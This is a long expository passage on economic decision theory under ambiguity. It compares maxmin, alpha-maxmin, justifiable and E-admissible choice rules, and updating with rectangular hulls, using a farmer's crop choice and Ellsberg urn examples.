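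The last two rules each average a maxmin completion with another completion. *From Preferences to Choice* (Girlanda 2014) studies the general case, in which a person must combine several completions to act. Each completion satisfies Consistency and independence for constant mixtures. If she accepts f over g whenever every completion ranks f at least as high, then her final score is a weighted sum of the completions' scores, under a technical condition on how those scores vary together. Girlanda compares this result to John Harsanyi's theorem that a society which respects unanimous preferences must add up its members' utilities.

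If the farmer considers acting on the prior 0.5, which values sorghum at 5, and the maxmin rule, which values it at 3, equal weights give 4. This is Kopylov's rule. If she considers the maxmin rule and its optimistic opposite, which values sorghum at 7, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the α-maxmin rule. *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) also treats that rule as combining two evaluations within one person.

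The farmer may also be unsure about the weights. Girlanda shows that a person who is pessimistic about which completion to trust uses the least favourable weights in some set. If the farmer thinks that maxmin deserves a weight between 0.25 and 0.75, and the prior 0.5 deserves the rest, she gives maxmin 0.75, and sorghum scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5. Sorghum scores 3 only if she allows maxmin a weight of 1. So pessimism about the completions does not by itself reproduce the 2010 model.

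### When the justified preference is not unanimity

So far the justified preference has followed the unanimity rule. To see that subsidised sorghum is better than plain sorghum under this rule, the farmer must be able to compare them under the same weather and the same prior. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) describes people who do not make such comparisons. They rank f above g only if the lowest expected utility of f over one prior set is at least as high as the highest expected utility of g over another.

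When both sets run from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest value of subsidised sorghum is 4 and the highest value of plain sorghum is 7, so the farmer cannot rank them. She could rank them only if the subsidy were at least 4.

*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) goes in the other direction. It ranks f above g if f has both the higher lowest value and the higher highest value. When all three relations use the same priors, the twofold relation ranks the fewest pairs and this one ranks the most:

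| Pair | Twofold | Unanimity | Hope-and-prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised and plain sorghum | gap | subsidised | subsidised |
| Subsidised sorghum and rice | gap | gap | subsidised |
| Sorghum and the lease | gap | gap | gap |

The hope-and-prepare relation casts some doubt on security-potential dominance, because the axiom amounts to Consistency with that relation. A farmer who could defend all of the relation's rankings would have to obey the axiom. But the relation ranks subsidised sorghum above rice, and a neighbour who expects a wet summer can reply that at p = 0.3 rice is worth 7 and subsidised sorghum only 4. This ranking is a reasonable way to settle a forced choice, but the farmer has not proved it.

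The twofold relation with equal sets differs from the unanimity rule, but the two can have the same completion. Security and potential depend only on comparisons with constant acts, and the two relations agree on those comparisons. Frick and colleagues show that security-potential dominance then gives the same α-maxmin rule for both. With α = 0.75, a farmer who cannot show that the subsidy makes sorghum better will still choose subsidised sorghum, which has a value of 5, over plain sorghum, which has a value of 4.

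With different sets, the person weights the lowest value over the first set and the highest value over the second. If the second set contains only p₀, the result is Kopylov's rule again. Two farmers could therefore both value sorghum at 4 in the same way but have different justified preferences, and their choices between acts would never reveal the difference. One farmer can show that any constant act worth at least 5 is as good as sorghum, while the other can show this only for constant acts worth at least 7.

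In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, the preference is incomplete because some acts are complex, not because evidence is poor. The person has a single prior but fully understands only simple acts, which have at most N different values. She compares any other act using two simple acts, the best one that is never better than it and the worst one that is never worse.

Suppose N = 2, and a plan to plant several crops yields 9, 6 or 0 in three equally likely kinds of summer. Its best simple lower bound is (6, 6, 0), worth 4, and its lowest simple upper bound is (9, 9, 0), worth 6. She cannot rank the plan against a constant act worth anything between 4 and 6. Under Caution, she values the plan at 4. The paper also considers an opposite axiom, Abandon, under which she takes an uncertain act over a constant one unless she can justify the constant one, so she values the plan at 6. Frick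 and colleagues show that their axiom covers the values in between. For example, a weight of α = 0.75 on the lower value gives 4.5. All of these values stand in for the plan's exact expected value, which is 5. An adviser who calculated it could close this gap in her ranking, but not the one between sorghum and rice.

Each of these completions gives every act a score, which makes behavior transitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) starts from relations that may be neither complete nor transitive, and examines the effect of adding only completeness. The person then accepts f over g if it passes either of two dual tests. With a single prior set, one favourable prior is enough.

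### What should a person do when forced to choose?

Caution looked worst when it required a person who knew nothing about the states to refuse an act worth 1 in every state but one, where it lost 0.01. Every alternative can accept that act over a constant act worth 0:

- The α-maxmin rule does so unless α is above about 0.99.
- If the best guess gives the bad state a probability of one half, Kopylov's rule does so unless ε is above about 0.98.
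- A variational farmer does so if her penalty exceeds 0.01 on the priors that make the bad state nearly certain.

Even a slight departure from maxmin avoids its most embarrassing result. The forum post *Knightian uncertainty* rejects the maxmin rule because an agent who follows it acts as if ambiguity were always resolved adversarially. A farmer might reasonably assume that about a dishonest seed dealer, but not about the weather, which is not an adversary.

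The rules differ more in how they treat improvements that she can prove. Suppose C consists of three forecasts and their weighted averages. One plan is worth 3, 7 and 7 under the three forecasts, and another is worth 3, 3 and 7. The first is justifiably better, by 4 under the second forecast. But both range from 3 to 7, so the maxmin rule ties them, as does the α-maxmin rule for every α. Kopylov's rule, with ε = 0.5 and the average of the forecasts as the best guess, ranks the first plan higher, by about 4.3 to 3.7.

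Consistency permits such ties. A version that also preserved strict rankings would rule them out, but *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* points out that such a version conflicts with Caution and continuity for a broad class of incomplete preferences. Kopylov's rule avoids the conflict if ε is below 1 and the best guess is not on the edge of C. Any provable strict improvement then raises an act's expected utility under the best guess and cannot lower its worst case.

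This makes the case for Kopylov's rule the strongest of the four for someone who has a best guess, even one she cannot defend. The variational rule also requires a best guess, along with a schedule of penalties, and it can fail to rank a provably better act higher. With the penalty above, the acts (100, 0) and (65, 15) both score 31, although the first is at least as good under every prior and strictly better under all but one. For someone without a best guess, the α-maxmin rule has the advantage of treating symmetrical acts alike, but it produces ties like the one between the two plans.

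None of the rules provides a justification for the numbers it uses. The farmer plants sorghum if α = 0.7 and leases if α = 0.8, and she has no more proof for one weight than for the other. But nobody can convince her that either weight is wrong, so both choices are subjectively rational.

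## Counting a choice as justified when one prior supports it

The farmer can defend planting sorghum by citing the forecast of 0.7, and she can defend leasing by citing the forecast of 0.3. Neither defence would convince a neighbour who took the other forecast seriously, but each shows that the choice fits a belief she has not ruled out. Lehrer and Teper (2011), in *Justifiable preferences*, build a whole preference on this weaker standard:

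f ≿ g if and only if EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for at least one p in C

This justifiable preference needs the support of only one prior, unlike the farmer's justified preference, which needs every prior to agree. With priors from 0.3 to 0.7, sorghum is justifiable against rice under the prior 0.7, and rice is justifiable against sorghum under the prior 0.3, so the two crops tie. Sorghum and the lease also tie. Plain sorghum is not justifiable against subsidised sorghum, which is worth 1 more under every prior.

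### The mirror image of unanimity

An act fails the test only when every prior puts the other act strictly ahead:

f is justifiable against g unless EU_p(g) > EU_p(f) for every p in C

The preference is complete because if f is not at least as good as g under any prior, then g is better under every prior, and so g is justifiable against f. It ranks one option strictly above another exactly when the first is better under every prior, which is the strict preference Bewley started from. All the pairs that the unanimity rule leaves unranked become ties, and so do a few that it ranks strictly, where the two options are equally good under some prior. For example, subsidised sorghum now ties with the lease because both are worth 4 at p = 0.3.

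Lehrer and Teper's axioms, as *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* restates them, include completeness, a form of continuity and full independence. Independence holds for the same reason as under the unanimity rule: mixing both acts with a third one never changes which of them a given prior favours. Two conditions take the place of transitivity:

- Unambiguous transitivity: if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h, provided that in one of the two comparisons the better act has an outcome at least as good in every state.
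- Favourable mixing: if g ≻ f, but some mixture of f and h is at least as good as g, then a mixture with more of h and less of f is also at least as good as g.

A numerical example illustrates the second condition. Sorghum is never worth more than 7, so the farmer strictly prefers 8 for certain. Mixing sorghum half and half with a riskier crop, (14, 0), gives (12, 0), which is worth 8.4 at p = 0.7 and is therefore justifiable against 8. At that prior, sorghum alone is worth less than 8, so the riskier crop must be worth more than 8, and increasing its share raises the mixture's value.

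### What an agent loses with transitivity

Choosing a sure 4 over sorghum is justifiable because sorghum is worth only 3 at p = 0.3. Choosing sorghum over a sure 6 is justifiable because sorghum is worth 7 at p = 0.7. But choosing a sure 4 over a sure 6 is not justifiable. No single forecast supports both of the first two choices.

A farmer with a contract worth 6 for certain could exchange it for sorghum, then exchange sorghum for the lease, and lose 2 whatever the weather. She can refuse either trade, as a farmer who picks carelessly can, but the rule gives her no reason to. The rule also doesn't assign sorghum a single value, since sorghum ties with every constant act from 3 to 7. Someone who has to act needs a further rule for choosing among ties, and that rule has to settle most of the choices that completeness was supposed to settle.

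Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, nevertheless use the justifiable rule for behavior and pair it with a justified preference that follows the unanimity rule. Their main axiom is Possibility, which extends Caution from constant acts to all acts:

Possibility: if f ≿_J g does not hold, then g ≿_B f.

Possibility makes sorghum tie with both 4 and 6, so a farmer who accepts it has to give up transitivity. Someone who likes both axioms can keep only one in full. If she keeps transitivity for all acts and restricts Possibility to constant ones, she gets the maxmin rule, and if she does the reverse, she gets the justifiable rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this exchange is the only formal difference between their model and the 2010 one. To complete the justified preference, the maxmin farmer gives up independence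 and the other farmer gives up transitivity.

A second axiom, Strong Consistency, requires her to choose f over g whenever her justified preference for f would still hold after small errors in the description of both acts. Her justified preference for subsidised sorghum over the lease would no longer hold if the lease were worth 4.001, so she may take either.

When the farmer behaves this way, Savage's test with a small bonus can detect gaps in her justified preference. If every bonus on f, however small, makes her always choose f over g, then f is at least as good as g under every prior in C, so her justified preference ranks f at least as high as g. A tiny bonus on subsidised sorghum makes her always choose it over the lease, but a tiny bonus on either sorghum or rice doesn't make her always choose it over the other.

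Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also let some priors count for less than others. A prior p then supports f over g only if f beats g under p by at least c(p), a penalty that is higher for less plausible priors. Suppose the penalty is 25(p − 0.5)², as it was for the variational farmer. A lease worth 3.9 beats sorghum by 0.9 at p = 0.3, but the penalty there is 1, and no other prior supports the lease either. She therefore now plants sorghum every time, though she still cannot prove that she should. Sorghum ties with constant acts worth 4 to 6 instead of 3 to 7, so the penalty reduces the intransitivity without removing it.

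### Necessary and possible preferences

Pairing "all" with "some" does not require probabilities. *Necessary and possible preference structures* (Giarlotta and Greco, 2013) describes a person's preferences with two relations. The necessary preference is transitive but may be incomplete, and the possible preference extends it. For any two options, either the first is necessarily at least as good as the second, or the second is possibly at least as good as the first. Chaining a necessary ranking with a possible one gives a possible ranking. For example, subsidised sorghum is necessarily at least as good as plain sorghum, which is possibly at least as good as a sure 6, so subsidised sorghum is possibly at least as good as a sure 6. A chain can fail only when both rankings are merely possible, as with 4, sorghum and 6.

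Decision analysts use the same idea in a procedure called robust ordinal regression. The analyst asks the client for a few rankings and keeps every way of evaluating the options that fits those rankings. The analyst then reports which other rankings are necessary, meaning they hold under all the remaining evaluations, and which are possible, meaning they hold under at least one. Suppose the farmer tells an analyst only that each crop is at least as good as 3 for certain. This requires 10p ≥ 3 for the first crop and 10 − 10p ≥ 3 for the second, so the analyst recovers exactly the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The necessary rankings are then her justified preference, and the possible rankings are her justifiable preference.

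### Three options at once

So far the farmer has compared two acts at a time. Now suppose she can choose among sorghum, rice and the lease.

The lease is justifiable against each crop because its value of 4 exceeds sorghum's when p is below 0.4 and rice's when p is above 0.6. But no prior makes the lease the best of the three, because at least one crop is always worth 5 or more. Sorghum is when p is at least 0.5, and rice is when p is at most 0.5.

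This problem has the same cause as the intransitivity. Only a low forecast justifies choosing the lease over sorghum, and only a high one justifies choosing it over rice, but the farmer cannot hold both forecasts at once.

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, asks for one prior that covers the whole menu. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one prior in C. Pairwise maximality asks only that no other option on the menu be strictly better under every prior. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare these rules with maxmin on a menu with the same structure. For the farmer, the rules allow:

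| Rule | Sorghum | Rice | Lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise maximality | yes | yes | yes |
| E-admissibility | yes | yes | no |
| Maxmin | no | no | yes |

For the farmer, the maxmin rule selects the lease, the only option that E-admissibility excludes. The loss from following maxmin can be small. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a coin-tossing example with six options in which maxmin picks a sure gain of 2.35, although under every admissible prior some other option is worth at least 2.4. The farmer loses more, because whatever the chance of a dry summer, one of the crops is worth at least 1 more than the lease.

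Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend their rule to menus by pairwise maximality, so their farmer may still lease. *Justifiable choice* (Heller, 2012) gives axioms for a person who chooses an option if and only if it is best under at least one prior in a set. Its central axiom compares each option with mixtures of the options on the menu, even if the person cannot choose those mixtures. An equal mixture of sorghum and rice is worth 5 for certain, which is more than the lease is worth, so Heller's rule excludes leasing.

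### Is the lease a mistake?

Levi (1999) argues in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* that a person should not judge an option admissible if no expectation she permits makes it best, just as she should not judge a proposition true if she has ruled it out as impossible.

He also argues that pairwise comparisons lose information. If the value of the lease rises from 4 to 5.5, every pair on the menu remains a gap, so pairwise maximality treats the two menus alike. But the lease worth 5.5 is the best option when p = 0.5, while the lease worth 4 is not best at any p. Levi makes the point with a choice between not gambling and two gambles on opposite outcomes. Not gambling can be best if each gamble wins 45 or loses 55, but not if each wins 55 or loses 45.

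Under E-admissibility, the farmer may choose the lease when the only alternative is sorghum, and when the only alternative is rice, but not when both are available. Levi accepts this consequence. It is less strange than it sounds, because every forecast low enough to favour the lease over sorghum also favours rice over the lease, so no forecast makes the lease the best of the three.

A defender of the lease can answer that although an adviser can prove that one of the crops is better than the lease, he can't tell the farmer which one. If she plants sorghum and the right probability was 0.3, she would have done better to lease. Under the 2010 standard, a choice is subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that it is wrong, so leasing seems to qualify.

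The adviser's best reply is to suggest tossing a coin to decide between the crops. The toss is worth 5 under every prior, so he can name an alternative and prove that it is better than the lease. The toss also beats the lease under the maxmin rule, because 5 is higher than 4. Schervish and colleagues prove that such a reply always exists when C is closed. If an option is not best under any prior in C, some mixture of the options that are best under some prior is strictly better than it under every prior. Pairwise maximality and E-admissibility therefore allow the same choices whenever the menu contains all mixtures, a result Schervish and colleagues credit to Peter Walley. On such a menu the maxmin choice is also best under some prior, because an option that is worse than another under every prior also has a lower minimum.

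The dispute is about whether the farmer can mix. Levi regards menus that contain every mixture as the exception, and points out that if they were the rule, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. That seems right about menus in general, but the farmer can easily toss a coin. Sticking to the result is harder. Once the coin has landed on sorghum, a maxmin farmer scores sorghum at 3 and the lease at 4, so she wants to lease. The coin helps her only if she binds herself to the result. Planting half the field with each crop avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a toss.

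If she can split the field or commit to following the coin toss, an adviser can demonstrate that leasing is a mistake. If she can do neither, leasing remains subjectively rational, but only as insurance, and she cannot defend it with any belief she holds about the weather.

An agent can also keep some caution without choosing options that are not best under any prior. According to *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, Levi uses security to break ties when more than one option is permissible. If the farmer first discards options that are not E-admissible and then compares the rest by their lowest expected utility, she leases when the only alternative is a single crop and plants one of the crops when both are available. The same two steps give the usual preference for Ellsberg's known urn, since either bet is permissible and the known urn is more secure.

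E-admissibility also responds more predictably than maxmin to better evidence. Troffaes notes that shrinking the prior set can only remove options under E-admissibility and pairwise maximality. Under maxmin, it can bring back excluded options. If the farmer's range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55, each crop scores 4.5 and the maxmin rule switches to crops it had excluded.

### Joining "all" and "some" in one family

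The unanimity and justifiable rules are the extreme cases of a family that *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* calls generalized Bewley preferences. Suppose the farmer consults several advisers, each with their own set of priors. She counts f as at least as good as g if it is at least as good under every prior in at least one adviser's set. This is the unanimity rule when there is only one adviser, and the justifiable rule when each adviser has a single prior.

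These preferences satisfy full independence but can violate both completeness and transitivity. The paper studies what happens when completeness returns, and what happens when a weak form of transitivity does:

Constant-bound transitivity means that if a constant act x is at least as good as an act f, and f is at least as good as a constant act y, then x is at least as good as y.

This is the condition the farmer broke with 4, sorghum and 6. It holds exactly when every two advisers have at least one prior in common. Completeness needs the opposite kind of relationship. It fails if there is some act whose value splits every adviser's priors, with some above a given constant and some below it, because then no adviser can rank the two. With two states and two advisers, we can read the results off their ranges:

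| First adviser | Second adviser | Complete? | Constant-bound transitive? | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | no | yes | unanimity over 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.7 | yes | no | justifiable over 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | yes | yes | expected utility with p = 0.5 |

In the first row, neither adviser can rank sorghum against a sure 5. In the second row, one adviser is certain that sorghum is worth at least 5.5 and the other that it is worth at most 4.5, so each gives the farmer an answer, but the answers conflict.

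The general theorems use a second test, which f passes against g if every adviser has at least one prior that supports f. If f fails the first test against g, every adviser has a prior that favours g, so g passes the second test against f. Accepting an act that passes either test therefore guarantees completeness. Constant-bound transitivity corresponds to requiring f to pass both tests. When both axioms hold, the tests always agree, and the farmer can average f's advantage over g in the two tests.

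In the last row of the table, both advisers have more than one prior and leave some acts unranked, yet the farmer who listens to both behaves as if she were sure that p = 0.5. With only two states, every preference in the family that satisfies both axioms is expected utility with a single prior. So a farmer who faces only dry and wet summers, and who keeps independence in full, must act on one probability to have both completeness and even this weak form of transitivity.

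## Updating both preferences when information arrives

So far the decision maker has mostly chosen once, using the evidence she had. But evidence often arrives in stages, and she may be able to revise her choice. She then needs a rule for updating both preferences. The most natural rule works well for the justified preference but can cause the behavioral preference to reverse.

### Updating one prior at a time

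Suppose she learns that the true state lies in an event E, which is a set of states. Bayes' rule turns a prior p into

p_E(F) = p(E ∩ F) / p(E), for every event F

Prior-by-prior updating applies this rule to each prior in C separately, which gives a new set C_E. E must have positive probability under every prior. If each prior is one expert's opinion, C_E contains those experts' opinions after they learn that E occurred.

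Two conditions describe how preferences before and after learning an event E might be related. Here ≿_E denotes a preference after learning E, and fEg denotes the act that gives f's outcome if E occurs and g's outcome otherwise.

- Consequentialism: if f and g have the same outcome in every state in E, then f ~_E g.
- Dynamic consistency: f ≿_E g if and only if fEg ≿ g.

Under consequentialism, the decision maker ignores states that she knows did not occur. Under dynamic consistency, she finds f at least as good as g after learning E exactly when she already finds fEg, the plan that follows f if E occurs and g otherwise, at least as good as g. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019) shows that dynamic consistency implies consequentialism. If f and g agree on E, then fEg is the same as g and gEf is the same as f, so each must be at least as good as the other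 after she learns E.

The unanimity rule satisfies both conditions. For any prior p,

EU_p(fEg) − EU_p(g) = p(E) · [EU_{p_E}(f) − EU_{p_E}(g)]

because the two acts on the left differ only inside E. Since p(E) is positive, the differences on the two sides have the same sign. Every prior in C therefore favours fEg over g exactly when every updated prior favours f over g. Faro and Lefort also confirm the converse, which economists had long treated as a folk theorem: the justified preference is dynamically consistent only if its new prior set is C_E.

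This argument compares two acts under the same prior. The maxmin rule evaluates each act under the prior that is worst for that act, and new information can change which prior that is.

### A preference that reverses after the news

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, show the problem with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion, so the probability of blue, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a ball, and the decision maker chooses between two bets:

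| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Let the prize of 10 be worth 1 to her and a loss be worth 0. Bet f wins with probability 1 − b, which lies between 1/3 and 1. Bet g wins with probability 2/3 whatever b is. Her justified preference does not rank the two bets, and the maxmin rule chooses g because its lowest winning probability is 2/3, while that of f is 1/3.

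Before the bet pays out, she will learn whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets win and she is indifferent. If it is not, the probability of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 when b = 2/3 to 1 when b = 0. Bet f now wins only on red and bet g only on blue, so their lowest values are 1/3 and 0, respectively. Under the maxmin rule, she now prefers f.

She therefore prefers g today, although she knows that tomorrow she will either prefer f or be indifferent. This violates dynamic consistency. If E is the event "not green", then fEg has the same outcomes as f, so given her later preference for f, dynamic consistency would require f ≿ g beforehand.

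The reversal comes from hedging. Act g wins on both blue and green, which together have a probability of exactly 2/3, so it doesn't matter how the balls divide between them. The news that the ball is not green rules out one of these colors, and the probability that g wins, which the decision maker knew exactly, could now be anywhere between 0 and 2/3. Better forecasts helped the farmer close a gap in the justified preference, but this news opens one, because she could previously prove that g was better than a constant act worth 1/2 and now cannot.

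If b is 2/3, the urn contains no green balls and Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after "green". The journal version of the paper, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, avoids this by restricting b to values from 1/6 to 1/2. The reversal remains, since maxmin ranks g above f beforehand, by 2/3 to 1/2, but f above g after "not green", by 2/5 to 1/3.

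The reversal can cost her money. Suppose she starts with f in the original example, and a dealer offers to swap it for g, charging a fee worth 0.1. She accepts, since g is worth far more to her. If the ball is not green, she pays another 0.1 to get f back. If it is green, she wins, as she would have with f. Either way, she ends up worse off than if she had kept f.

She can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, but then she has a reason to avoid the news. Holding g without hearing the news is worth 2/3 to her. If she hears the news and is free to trade, she will end up with the outcomes of f, which are worth 1/3, so she would give up as much as 1/3 to avoid hearing it.

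### Inconsistency as a result of forced choice

Faro and Lefort keep prior-by-prior updating for both preferences and accept such reversals. Their two axioms link the justified preference before the news directly to behavior after it:

- Intertemporal Consistency: if fEg ≿_J g before the news, then f ≿_B g after learning E.
- Intertemporal Default to Certainty: if k is a constant act and fEk ≿_J k does not hold before the news, then k ≻_B f after learning E.

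If E contains every state, she has learned nothing, and the axioms reduce to Consistency and Default to Certainty. Faro and Lefort assume that the justified preference meets the usual conditions and that the behavioral preference after the news is complete, transitive, continuous and non-trivial. Their Theorem 1 shows that the two axioms then hold exactly when there is a set of priors C such that the unanimity rule over C describes the justified preference before the news and the maxmin rule over C_E describes behavior after it.

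To find the value of f after "not green", take a constant act k worth x, and consider the plan of holding f if the ball is not green and k if it is. The plan's expected utility is 1/3 + (2/3 − b)x. This is at least x when 1/3 ≥ (1/3 + b)x, which holds for every b only if x is at most 1/3. For such x, she can justify the plan over k, and Intertemporal Consistency implies that f is at least as good as k after the news. For any higher x she can't, and Intertemporal Default to Certainty requires her to take k. Bet f is therefore worth 1/3, as it was under prior-by-prior updating. The same calculation gives 0 for g.

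Neither axiom involves her behavior before the news, so her earlier and later choices need not agree. Faro and Lefort think this is right. Their decision maker has incomplete preferences and uses the maxmin rule only when she has to choose. They find dynamic consistency compelling for rankings based on hard evidence, and those rankings satisfy it. When she chose g over f, she had no proof that g was better, so she doesn't retract any argument by later choosing f.

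They also have a practical reason. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that prior-by-prior updating makes maxmin choices dynamically consistent if the prior set has a structure called rectangularity. Epstein and Schneider noted that the prior set for the three-colour urn lacks this structure, and Faro and Lefort cite later work arguing that the condition is too strict for many applications.

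### Enlarging the prior set

Bastianello and colleagues think a rational person should be dynamically consistent even in choices she cannot justify. They argue that she would be embarrassed by a choice she is sure to regret whatever she learns, so that choice would not be subjectively rational in the sense of Gilboa and colleagues. To prevent this, they add priors until the maxmin rule no longer produces reversals.

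Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible pieces of news, exactly one of which will arrive. The rectangular hull of C is the set of all priors of the form

p₀(E₁) · p₁(· | E₁) + … + p₀(Eₙ) · pₙ(· | Eₙ), with p₀, p₁, …, pₙ all in C

Here p₀ gives the probability of each piece of news, and the other priors give the beliefs after that news. The hull thus combines one expert's probability that the ball is green with another expert's beliefs if it is not. A set is rectangular if it equals its own hull.

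In the urn, let t be the probability of "not green" and q the probability of red given "not green". Under every prior in C, tq = 1/3, because a third of the balls are red. In the hull, t and q vary independently from 1/3 to 1. Bet f wins with probability 1 − t(1 − q), which is lowest at t = 1 and q = 1/3, where it is 1/3. Bet g wins with probability 1 − tq, which falls to 0 when t and q are both 1. The decision maker now prefers f from the start.

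| Priors | f before | g before | f after "not green" | g after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b from 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Its hull | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| b from 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Its hull | 1/2 | 4/9 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

The last two columns do not change, because updating the hull gives the same beliefs as updating the original set.

To justify the hull, Bastianello and colleagues revise the justified preference before completing it. The revised preference may drop old rankings but not add new ones. It must keep every ranking that the original would make after each piece of news, and every ranking between acts whose outcomes depend only on which news arrives, because neither kind of comparison causes a reversal. The most incomplete preference that meets these conditions is the unanimity rule over the hull. Applying Consistency and Default to Certainty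 to this revised preference then gives the maxmin rule over the hull. Enlarging the original set only partway to the hull may not remove the reversal. In the example with b between 1/6 and 1/2, the hull has two corners that the original set lacks. Adding only the one where red has probability 1/5 leaves f valued at 1/2 and g at 2/3 before the news, so the reversal remains.

### The cost of the larger set

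The only known fact about the urn was that a third of the balls are red. This no longer holds in the hull, where the probability of red, tq, ranges from 1/9 to 1.

The second example in the 2020 paper shows the effect. Let f′ be a bet that wins only on red, and let g be a bet that wins on blue or green. Under every prior in C, f′ wins with probability 1/3 and g with probability 2/3, so the decision maker's justified preference ranks g above f′. The hull adds a prior that makes red certain, so her justified preference no longer ranks g above f′. The maxmin rule then scores f′ at 1/9 and g at 0, so her behavioral preference ranks f′ above g.

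The journal version retells this as a decision about a lockdown. A new virus may be deadly (red), a false alarm (blue) or a known seasonal flu (green). The government will be popular only if it locks down when the virus is deadly or stays open when it is not. The experts put the probability of a false alarm between 1/90 and 59/90, but all agree that staying open is twice as likely to be popular as locking down. If the government will soon learn whether the virus is a flu, the hull leads it to lock down, because the lowest probability of popularity is about 0.12 with a lockdown and 0.04 without.

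Bastianello and colleagues accept this result. They say that the coming news makes the decision more ambiguous, and that a cautious government should take this into account. But they note that the government would not regret staying open if the virus turned out to be a flu. This choice therefore did not involve sure regret, which was the main argument for enlarging the set.

The hull also depends on which news comes first. If the decision maker were to learn first whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, and g would keep its score of 2/3. If she is to learn first whether it is green, g scores 0. This difference remains even if she can't change her bet after hearing the news, and it is hard to defend as a response to evidence about the urn.

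The hull does less damage when the priors disagree less. With b between 1/6 and 1/2, it still removes the proof that g is better than f′, but she chooses g because it scores 4/9 and f′ scores 1/5.

### Three requirements that conflict

*Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) gives a four-colour example in which the conflict is even sharper. An urn has as many red balls as yellow ones, and as many blue balls as pink ones. Bet h pays 1 on blue or yellow. Those two colours always make up half the urn, so h is worth 1/2 under every admissible prior. The alternative, k, pays 1/2 for certain. The decision maker can show that h and k are equally good, and Consistency requires her to treat them that way.

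She will first learn either that the ball is red or blue, or that it is yellow or pink. After either announcement, h could win with any probability from 0 to 1, so if she is averse to ambiguity, she strictly prefers k. Dynamic consistency then requires her to prefer k beforehand. She has to give up part of Consistency, dynamic consistency or ambiguity aversion.

Ceron and Vergopoulos weaken Consistency. Before the news arrives, the decision maker's behavior must follow a justified ranking only if the next piece of news will settle the outcomes of the acts being ranked, or if the ranking would hold after every possible piece of news. They extend Caution similarly, so that she chooses an act whose outcome the news will settle over any other act, unless she could justify strictly preferring the other act after at least one possible piece of news.

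These axioms lead to the maxmin rule over the rectangular hull without requiring a second justified preference. They also apply to any number of periods and to payoffs spread over time. The construction starts with the beliefs she could hold in the last period, combines them with every admissible belief about the news just before that period, and repeats this step back to the present.

In the four-colour urn, the hull no longer links the number of red balls to the number of yellow ones. Bet h can then be worth anything from 0 to 1, so its score is the lowest of these values, 0. The decision maker would prefer a constant act worth 0.01 to a bet worth 1/2 under every original prior.

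Ceron and Vergopoulos concede that Consistency is practically true by definition if a justified ranking is one that the decision maker can convince others to accept. They therefore read the justified preference as agreement among all the admissible priors. Such agreement is necessary to convince others but not sufficient, because someone who insists on dynamic consistency might still object. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2018) likewise find, in *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information*, that a dynamically consistent person may have to act on priors outside those her information supports. Under their further axioms, the priors she acts on stay within the rectangular hull but need not include all of it.

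Replacing h with h+, which pays 0.1 more in every state, causes trouble for Faro and Lefort as well. Under every admissible prior h+ is worth 0.6, so she can prove that it is better than k and will choose it. But after either announcement its lowest value is 0.1, so the maxmin rule makes her exchange it for k. She had a proof for her first choice but has none for the exchange that undoes it. The forced-choice defence explains why she may change her mind, but she has still followed a plan that she could have proved to be worse than keeping h+.

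If she used the hull, she would choose k from the start. She would avoid the exchange and any fee for it, but get the same inferior outcome.

### News and the α-maxmin rule

The α-maxmin rule adds a problem of its own, because different weights and prior sets can produce the same choices. Frick and colleagues show that these choices can come apart after news. Their example has three states and two people, each of whose prior sets consists of two priors and everything between them:

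| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the worst case | 3/4 | 1 |
| One end of the prior set | (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Other end | (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Value of a bet on state 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of state 1 after ruling out state 3 | 2/7 to 10/11 | 1/2 to 4/5 |
| Value of the bet after ruling out state 3 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

Before the news, the two people agree about every pair of acts. Once they learn that state 3 did not occur, only the first would exchange the bet for a constant act worth 0.47. Someone who knows only their earlier choices therefore cannot work out what prior-by-prior updating requires of either.

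The justified preference determines the prior set, which solves this part of the problem. Frick and colleagues use an intertemporal version of security-potential dominance, the axiom behind their static model. It requires the decision maker to choose f over g after learning E if, before the news, f had both more security and more potential than g, counting only the outcomes in E. Their Theorem 2 shows that, if her behavior after the news still satisfies the usual axioms, this condition holds exactly when she applies an α-maxmin rule to the updated set C_E.

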